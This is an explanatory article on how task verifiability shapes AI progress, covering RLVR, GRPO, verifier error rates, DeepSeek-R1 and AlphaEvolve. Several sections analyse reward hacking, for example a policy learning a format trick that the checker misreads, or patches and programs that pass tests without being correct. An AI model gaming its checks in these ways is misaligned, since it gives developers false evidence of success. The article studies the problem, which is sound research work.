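# How verifiability shapes AI progress in mathematics, software and robotics

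## What does it mean for a task to be verifiable?

In artificial intelligence, a task is verifiable to the extent that a judge can tell successful attempts from failed ones quickly, reliably, automatically and with few resources. A widely held view is that verifiability is the best guide to where AI will improve, with the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can score the output using few resources. A more disputed claim is that physical robot tasks are more verifiable than theorem proving, because a camera can show whether a cup has reached the shelf and because simulation might let robots make attempts using almost no resources.

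Both claims concern reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, the model or program that chooses actions. An action might be the next word of a proof, the next line of code or the next movement of a robot arm. An attempt is one complete try at a task, ending in a result that can be judged. The verifier judges that result, and it can be an answer key, a test suite, a sensor, a person or another trained model. Its judgement is converted into a number called the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. When an automatic check supplies the reward, researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy doesn't need to be shown how to succeed, but the verifier must be able to recognise success, so much depends on how hard success is to recognise.

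### Solving and checking

AI researcher Jason Wei's July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* discusses the difference in effort between producing a solution and checking one. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates against the rules, but anyone can check a finished grid in moments. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, since it usually means doing the addition again. Some proposals are far easier to make than to check. Someone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population.

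Preparation can make a task easier to verify. Reading someone else's code to check that it works is tedious, but a good set of test cases, once written, can check any number of programs. Answer keys serve the same purpose in competition mathematics. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that a short final answer is trivial to check against a key but very hard to check without one, because the checker has to derive the answer more or less from scratch. Checking is easy during training because someone has already worked out the answers, but a new problem has no key.

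Researchers have measured how large the asymmetry is in practice. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 language models on nine benchmarks, both as solvers and as judges of solutions. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. It shows how much the answers improve if the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts one. Gains were higher on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual recall, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. For web research, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls, such as searches, that models made to find an answer and to check one. Checking took fewer calls on most of the tasks, and the asymmetry was greater on the harder ones.

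Matrix products can be checked without redoing the calculation, although Lu and colleagues also put matrix multiplication among the tasks with no shortcut for the checker. Freivalds' algorithm, a randomised test known since the 1970s, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and catches wrong products with far less arithmetic than computing the product again. The asymmetry between solving and checking therefore depends on the best known check as well as on the task.

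Verifiability is also not quite the same as the asymmetry between solving and checking. A computer can check a 900-digit sum instantly, so the task is highly verifiable, even though checking the sum takes as much work as computing it. Training needs verdicts that are reliable and take little effort to produce. The asymmetry explains why the training is worth doing, because if checking took as much work as solving, whoever could build the verifier could have built the solver.

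### Two lists of conditions

Wei's essay turns the observation into a prediction, the "verifier's law": how easily people can train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose here, as Wei gives no unit for either quantity. What the essay does give is five criteria:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
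2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the score can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical counterpart to the criterion of objective truth. It proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate when people disagree about the right output.

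As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. In the same passage, Wei concedes that a benchmark failing the first four criteria would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the argument a good deal, because if nearly every well-known benchmark is easy to check, AI's success on them doesn't show whether progress on hard-to-check tasks would have been slower.

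Andrej Karpathy's November 2025 essay *Verifiability* reaches a similar thesis from the history of computing. Karpathy argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could specify the job by writing down its rules. Neural networks changed the predictor, because training searches for a program that scores well on some objective, and nobody has to write the rules by hand. Karpathy's new predictor is whether an AI can "practice" the task. For that, the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt.

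People often cite the two essays together as one idea, but their lists overlap less than one might expect.

| Condition | Wei | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what success is | Objective truth | Not listed |
| Checks are quick and can run in parallel | Fast; scalable | Implied by "efficient" |
| The verdict follows real quality | Low noise | Not listed |
| The score has degrees | Continuous reward | Not listed |
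| An automatic process gives the score | Implied by speed and scale | Rewardable |
| The task can start afresh | Not listed | Resettable |
| Many attempts are affordable | Not listed | Efficient |

Wei's criteria describe the check, while Karpathy's describe the whole setting for practice. The difference hardly matters in mathematics and programming, where a failed attempt leaves nothing to clean up. It matters in robotics, because a robot that has knocked a cup off a table cannot try again until someone picks up the cup. Wei says the digital world has progressed much faster than the physical one because iteration is faster there, but iteration speed is not among the five criteria. A robot task could therefore meet all five and still be very hard to practise. Karpathy's list does not require the check to be accurate, so a camera system that scored every attempt instantly but often wrongly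 would satisfy it.

Neither list includes the work of deciding what to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) builds on Karpathy's idea, treats verifiability as a degree between 0 and 1, and models how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs. In that model, even a perfect automatic check leaves the effort of specification in place, because knowing whether an output is correct does not help anyone work out what the correct output is.

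### When checking is the harder part

Wei's diet example shows that checking a proposal can be harder than making one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who believe checking is easier have usually been thinking about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking is easier than solving among those problems, but they were picked for being easy to check, so they don't show that it is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

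The replies made two good objections. One commenter compared the example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the person who ordered it can say "could you make it taller?" Someone who delegates work can reject whatever is too hard to check. Others argued that the maker should hand over evidence along with the product. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is very hard for someone else to confirm that the result has exactly two prime factors unless the maker supplies them. The newsletter Computer Things explains that halting works the same way. If the claim is that a program halts in N steps, the checker can run it for N steps and see whether it has halted.

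One commenter noted that whether a program computes a given function is undecidable in general, but a machine can easily check whether a given text is a proof that it does. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize a related and popular belief, that discovering true assertions about a program is harder than checking supplied ones.

Wentworth answered that verification is hard when a claim covers all inputs, especially if an adversary may be choosing the input. On this view, writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure, and reviewing a paper looks easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. The opposing commenter replied that a correct report of a specific security flaw is usually easy to confirm, and that this is enough to make AI useful for oversight.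 Both can be right, because one working attack proves that a flaw exists, but even a hundred failed attacks don't prove that the software is secure. Another participant noted that repeatedly finding and fixing flaws never shows that the last one has been fixed.

A task's verifiability depends on whether a claim about all cases comes with evidence short enough to check. Mathematical claims often have such evidence, in the form of a proof. Software sometimes has it too, but usually has only tests. It is hard to say what the evidence would look like for a physical object in an open-ended world.

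### The cost of an attempt and the cost of a check

Three tasks can serve as examples from here on: writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, patching a bug in an existing program, and using a robot arm to pick up a toy and put it on a towel.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a lot of computation to produce, but people can check it with little effort. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude wrote the proof over 11 days in August 2026, with about six billion tokens (fragments of words) of output. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language whose software, a proof assistant, checks every step, so mathematicians can know that the logic holds without following the argument. Experts took months to verify Andrew Wiles's original proof, 129 pages written for human readers, and two months in, a reviewer's question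 exposed a critical gap. Machine checking still takes computing time. In theorem-proving experiments reported in *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, the graphics processors running the model sat nearly idle while ordinary processors checked each proof step.

For the patch, an attempt means writing code and a check means running the tests. A small library's tests may finish in seconds, while a large system's may need their own container and take a long time to run. In that case the tests become the bottleneck, as the proof checker did.

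For the robot, making an attempt takes much longer than checking it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the arm needs 60 seconds to move the toy, a helper needs 20 seconds to put it back, and a glance to see whether it worked takes one second. That allows about 44 attempts an hour, and an instant check would raise the number only to 45. So even if a robot task is easy to verify, in the sense that success is plain to see, we can't infer much about how fast a robot can learn it.

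A check that is easy for a person may still be hard for a machine. *Better Reward Models for Robots*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports how often a robot's policy succeeded at the toy task after training with different judges. The policy succeeded 75 percent of the time when a person assigned the rewards, 50 percent when RoboReward 8B, a model built to score robot attempts, assigned them, and 10 percent when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did. But a person cannot score millions of attempts.

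### One attempt and every situation

A verifier checks only the result it is given, but people usually want to know whether the policy will also do well in new situations.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a favorable case for verification. It says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2, so successfully checking one proof covers infinitely many cases. The check does not show that Claude is a reliable prover, and Claude may well fail on the next theorem. That matters little for trust, because Lean can check the next proof too before anyone relies on it.

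The patch falls in between. Tests also run before anyone uses the code, but they try a limited number of inputs, and users will supply others. A formal proof about the program can cover every input, but it takes more work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post in the LessWrong debate, Wentworth considers a contractor who delivers a large chunk of C code. He argues that expressing what the customer wants in a formal verification language would take at least as much work as writing the code.

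A camera can confirm that the robot has put the toy on the towel in this room and under this light, but tomorrow the towel may be crumpled or the toy wet. Repeated trials give more assurance. If a robot succeeds 300 times in a row, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time, provided that later conditions resemble those of the trials. In a home with children and dogs, they may not. Each new attempt can also be checked only after the arm has moved, when a failure has already done its damage.

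This helps explain how the claim about robots can be consistent with a comment on Wentworth's later post, which suggested that checking a physical product, such as an air-conditioning unit, may well be far harder than checking a mathematical proof. The commenter was asking whether the unit is any good, which depends on how it performs over years of use in all weathers. The claim about robots is based on single results, such as whether the unit is now hanging on the wall.

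### Passing the check and doing what people wanted

A verifier can err by accepting a failed attempt (a false positive) or rejecting a successful one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines the rates of these errors by comparing the reward r that the verifier gives with the reward r* that its designer intended. The false positive rate is P(r = 1 | r* = 0), the probability that the verifier gives a reward when none was intended, and the false negative rate is P(r = 0 | r* = 1).

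A checker can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones for ordinary reasons. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checkers of mathematical answers on correct answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them, and a full stop at the end of an expression could cause a rejection. One checker also accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, because it tolerated differences of one part in ten thousand.

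Proof assistants are far more reliable than this, but they are software and can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made two of Lean's ways of evaluating the same expression disagree. Lean could then prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and because anything follows from a contradiction, it could also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. Such bugs are a reason to use more than one checker, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* lists two independent external checkers for Claude's proof.

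A verifier can also apply the wrong test flawlessly. The specification gap is the difference between what a check tests and what people want. Whether a failure counts as a specification gap or a false positive depends on how one interprets the intention behind the check. Gupta and Joshi observe that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but a success if the designer wanted only the answer.

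A formal proof can be correct even if its statement doesn't match the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs, checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Whoever translated the problem into Lean may have dropped a hypothesis or used natural numbers where the original meant integers, which can change the problem because 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. There is very little room for such errors in Fermat's theorem, because people wrote the goal in one line and a program confirmed that it matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. There is far more room for error when a theorem rests on pages of new definitions.

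A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong if the tests leave something out. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks.

The robot's check might be a camera that detects whether the toy is on the towel. The owner also wanted the toy in one piece and the glass beside it upright, and would have said so if asked, but nobody thinks to list every such requirement. Other wishes are hard to specify at all. Wentworth, for example, has no idea how to write a test for choosing the best refrigerator by one's own long-term values.

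A policy learns whatever earns reward, so training can exploit any of these weak points. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy learns to score well without doing what the check was meant to measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives mathematically when reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that what developers observe during such training is not, in general, enough to detect the errors that the verifier accepts. Detecting them requires a separate source of truth. In the paper's experiments, auditing only some of the responses reduced accepted errors and made correct answers more frequent.

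## How does a cheap check become a capability?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses a verifier's results to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine which token it is likely to write next. The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO omits this network and compares several attempts at the same problem with each other.

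### One round of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break the loop into four steps:

1. The policy makes a group of attempts at one problem. Chance plays a part in each token it picks, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, here 1 or 0.
3. A formula compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

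The formula in the third step is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a competition problem, and 2 match the answer key. The group mean is 2/16 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each incorrect one has an advantage of (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. A rare success therefore counts seven times as much as each failure. If 14 of the 16 attempts were correct, each success would have an advantage of about +0.38, and each failure about −2.65.

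The update in the fourth step is Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), where θ is the weights, G is the number of attempts, η is the step size, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make attempt yᵢ at problem x more likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives DeepSeek's full version, which also limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of an attempt and penalizes drift from a reference model.

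Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. If a correct solution contains two errors that cancel out, or a detour, training reinforces those along with the rest. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that training still makes sound reasoning more likely on average if the group of attempts is large and sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The guarantee doesn't cover individual attempts. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested, among other things, whether a second model could work out the answer from the written reasoning alone, and concluded that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure reasoning that others can check.

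### Why the policy must sometimes succeed already

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the verdicts have no effect on the weights. For a policy that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
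|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 0% |

At a success rate of 0.001, about 62 of every 63 groups give the policy nothing to learn from. More computing time can make up for this with a language model, but the robot arm in the earlier example, at 44 attempts an hour, would succeed about once every 23 hours. In the model of training that Rad and colleagues analyze, a success rate that starts at exactly zero stays there however long training runs. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning therefore supply no signal.

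One remedy is a curriculum, which matches problems to the policy's current level. The simplest kind is a filter. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. This avoids empty updates, but filtering alone doesn't make hard problems solvable. Practice on easier problems has to raise the success rate on harder ones.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied when this happens. They trained small models from scratch on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had already seen. Their main measure was pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on familiar problems made the models solve them more reliably but did not change pass@128 on them. Training on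 problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20, where the original models had almost always failed. The gains vanished when the training problems were too far beyond what the models could do. The paper calls the range of difficulty that produced gains the "edge of competence".

Cai and colleagues add a few of a teacher's worked solutions to GRPO training. They let a model attempt each problem up to 256 times, then pick 10 problems that it rarely solves and 10 that it narrowly fails to solve. They train the model on the teacher's solutions to those 20, then apply ordinary GRPO, and run the whole cycle three times. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5.

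Partial credit is another remedy, which is why Wei's criteria include a reward that comes in degrees. In programming, the reward can be the share of tests that a program passes. Suppose none of the 16 programs is fully correct, but two pass one test out of three and the rest pass none. The rewards are 1/3 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale, so the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38. Training pushes toward the partly working programs as hard as it would toward complete solutions. This helps if passing one test is a step toward passing all three, but does harm if the two programs merely print the value that one test expects.

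A reward can also include partial credit for the steps of a solution. Zhang, Neubig and Yue had a program score each step against a known correct derivation, and found that including these scores in the reward reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy. They could do this because they had generated the problems themselves and knew every intermediate value, but these values are seldom known for ordinary problems.

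### What a verifier's mistakes do to training

A verifier that makes mistakes can still train a policy. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so its expected reward is 1 minus the false negative rate. An incorrect attempt earns 1 only if the verifier wrongly accepts it, so its expected reward is the false positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate.

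J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If a verifier rejects 30 percent of correct attempts and accepts 10 percent of incorrect ones, J is 0.6, and correct attempts still score higher on average. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J. Errors slow training but do not change where it ends if J is positive, while accuracy falls as training continues if J is negative. In their experiments with a small model learning to write Python, accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below, as predicted.

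A verifier with a high J can still reward many incorrect attempts. For example, a verifier that accepts every correct attempt and 2 percent of incorrect ones has a J of 0.98. If only 1 percent of attempts at a hard problem are correct, then out of 10,000 attempts it rewards all 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 incorrect ones, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

Whether this matters depends on what the 198 attempts have in common. If the verifier errs at random, they have nothing in common. Any particular wrong method is then rewarded only one time in 50, while a correct method is rewarded every time, so training favors the correct one.

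Suppose instead that all 198 use the same trick, such as writing the answer in a form that the checker misreads. The trick now always earns the same reward as a correct solution, and it is twice as common at the start. Rad and colleagues find that when several correct methods compete under GRPO, the one with the highest initial probability eventually crowds out the others. Their result concerns correct methods, but the same arithmetic should hold for anything that the verifier always accepts, so here the trick would crowd out the correct solutions.

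Reward hacking can therefore start without any intention to cheat, whenever the verifier consistently accepts some kind of failure and the policy comes across that failure more often than a real solution. It then makes the verifier less accurate. A developer who tested the verifier before training would have found it very accurate, with a false positive rate of 2 percent, because only 2 percent of incorrect attempts used the trick. That rate climbs toward 100 percent as the trick spreads.

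Random verifier errors affect training differently from consistent ones, which explains why experiments on verifier errors seem to contradict each other. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on simple Python problems and corrupted the test results at random. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed the whole group of results with probability p. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average training signal is (1 − 2p) times its normal strength. At p = 0.2, the signal keeps its direction and 60 percent of its strength. Up to that level, the average score stayed within about one point of training with clean results, although the margins of error allow for a larger loss. At p = 0.4, performance dropped substantially.

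Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass, and whose mistakes may not be random. The best score was 0.900 with clean tests. It fell to 0.871 with a language model of 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and to 0.704 with one of 4 billion.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied wrong answer keys, which repeat the same error every time a problem comes up. Earlier papers had reported that models learn nearly as well from entirely wrong keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data behind that claim and found that at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed those, accuracy was 8 to 10 percent lower with the wrong keys than with correct ones. The wrong answers came from the same base model they were training,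 so the keys rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. The average reward was 149 percent higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones, although accuracy was lower.

Mistakes of this kind are common in ordinary data. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular training set for database queries and corrected 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

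### DeepSeek-R1

RLVR became widely known in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which described two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, without first training it on worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers these models too, explains that all of R1-Zero's rewards came from simple rules that checked whether a mathematical answer matched the key, whether code ran correctly and whether the output had the required format. The model learned to reason at length without human demonstrations of reasoning.

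R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. None of its rules tested for readability, so this was a specification gap of the kind described earlier.

To fix these problems in the second model, R1, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, the company had the model generate many answers, kept the best, mixed them with other kinds of writing to make about 800,000 examples, and trained on those. A last round of reinforcement learning also used neural networks that predict human preferences. R1 learned to reason mainly through automatic checks, but the finished model also depended on a good deal of training that no rule could check.

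### Using a check without reinforcement learning

In rejection sampling, which DeepSeek used for R1, a verifier filters the model's answers, and the model trains on only the best ones, learning to imitate them as it would text written by people. Unlike GRPO, this method makes no direct use of the failures, but it is just as vulnerable to false positives. In the example above, keeping every accepted attempt would produce a training set that was two thirds wrong.

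A check can also choose among answers when someone uses the model, with no training. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, and a perfect verifier would find it. With the verifier that accepts 2 percent of incorrect attempts, the first accepted answer is wrong about two times in three. More attempts don't improve those odds, because the verifier still accepts wrong answers at the same rate.

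Evolutionary search puts the check inside a loop. The best-known example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system draws earlier programs from a database and uses language models to modify them. It compiles and scores the results, then returns only the best correct programs to the database for later rounds to build on. It also keeps some variety among these programs, so the search is less likely to settle too early on one approach.

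*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that, for mathematical problems, each program encodes a possible solution. One of Wei's examples is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Any smaller outer hexagon improves the score, so the search can advance in small steps. Wei notes that AlphaEvolve can "overfit" to a single problem without harm. In ordinary machine learning, a model has to do well on problems it has not seen, but here only the problem under study matters. The loop produces a better program or construction without having to change the language model itself.

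The method has also improved data center scheduling, matrix multiplication code and circuit designs, according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). It also works outside Google's own system, since the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

Running the evaluator may take little effort, but designing it can take a lot. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding constraints they had not thought to state and scores that would steer the system toward valid solutions. Evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, so a loophole in the evaluator is as much a problem here as in reinforcement learning.

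### New abilities or sharper ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and that training had narrowed the range of solutions.

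Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt per problem while lowering it with many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. Its average is 10 percent with one attempt, but with 128 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate to 100 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, the average with one attempt rises to 50 percent, while the average with 128 attempts falls from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent.

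Wen and colleagues replied that the measure was flawed. Many competition problems have short numerical answers, and a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right one through bad reasoning. They counted a problem as solved only if the answer was right and a language model also judged the reasoning correct. By that standard, a trained model with 32 billion parameters outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

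Luck is unlikely to explain the whole finding. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics questions that the models could solve. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 questions, and from the trained model for 23. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. However, they manually checked few problems, and Wen and colleagues relied on an automated judge, so it is still unclear how much of the base models' success was luck.

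Another reply, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), accepts that RLVR only sharpens existing skills but argues that this is enough to create new ones. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. At 70 percent per step, the probability is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168. Wang, Li and colleagues trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps. Some individual skills got worse during training, because GRPO maximizes the average reward, and gains on many problems can outweigh losses on a few.

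Wang and colleagues describe a success rate of 0.0024 as a lack of the ability, but whether a model has the ability depends on how many attempts it gets. At that rate, it would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27 percent of the time. The improvement still matters a great deal for further training. A group of 16 attempts contains a success about 4 percent of the time at the lower rate and 95 percent of the time at the higher one, so RLVR can now train directly on the five-step problem.

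Other experiments suggest that practicing steps separately is often not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed when a problem required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single operations barely helped with long chains, while training on chains helped with both chains and single operations. Combined problems seem to be better practice. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that the second required the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way reached 69 percent accuracy, compared with 40 percent when trained on the separate problems.

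There is also some evidence that models can apply what they learn from some combinations to new ones. The models in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) practiced arithmetic puzzles with three or four numbers and improved substantially on puzzles with five. They also produced kinds of solutions that the researchers had deliberately left out of training.

Reinforcement learning may not give a model an entirely new strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way at random. Each method suits one of the two types of problem in the test. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the model taught both methods had learned which to use and scored at least 95 percent. Models taught only one stalled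 at about 50 to 60 percent, and none learned the other.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the two sides studied problems of different difficulty. When the base model already solves nearly everything given enough attempts, as on standard mathematics benchmarks, RLVR can only make it more reliable. When the base model succeeds occasionally, RLVR can help it solve longer problems. This fits most of the evidence, including the arithmetic of empty groups. If they are right, training with a check can turn a weak ability into a strong one and build long solutions out of short ones, but the first successes must come from elsewhere, such as earlier training or a teacher. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about what longer training would do for a much larger model, which starts out with more to build on.

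The change that RLVR makes can be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model solve 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but substituted the RLVR-trained version's choice wherever the two models differed on the most likely next token. They replaced about 4 percent of tokens, which recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement from training. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent. Making the base model favor its own most likely solutions brought no gain on these problems, so the improvement didn't come only from suppressing unlikely choices. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4 percent. RLVR had apparently made the trained model lose some solutions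 that the base model could still find with a little guidance.

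## Does verifiability explain where AI has improved?

If automatic checks turn weak abilities into strong ones, AI should have improved most in the fields that have such checks. Mathematics fits this well. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that builds tests of AI, launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and very hard problems whose answers a program can check. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. Epoch later added a still harder set, Tier 4. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98 percent on that set.

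Showing that checkable fields improve faster than others requires comparing the same models on both kinds of work, so one high score isn't enough. The announcement allows a rough comparison because it also lists scores for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below shows what share of the points GPT-5.6 Sol missed were gained by the new model. On FrontierMath, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol was 17 points short of a perfect score, and GPT-6 Astra gained 14.6 of those points, or 86 percent.

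| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of remaining points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0 | 97.6 | 86% |
| BenchCAD | Computer-aided design | 83.3 | 95.9 | 75% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3 | 57.9 | 33% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1 | 41.4 | 28% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical answers | 60.5 | 63.4 | 7% |
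| DeepSWE | Coding | 72.7 | 74.1 | 5% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | Design | 47.4 | 50.0 | 5% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9 | 60.3 | 1% |

Mathematics improved the most, and medicine, design and life science were among the least improved, much as the thesis predicts. But coding is a standard example of a checkable field, and one of the two coding tests shows no more progress than design does. AutomationBench, which tests professional work, shows a far larger gain. A field's name doesn't reliably indicate how checkable its tasks are. Software can check many parts of professional work, such as whether an agent changed the right customer record, so the AutomationBench result may not be a counterexample.

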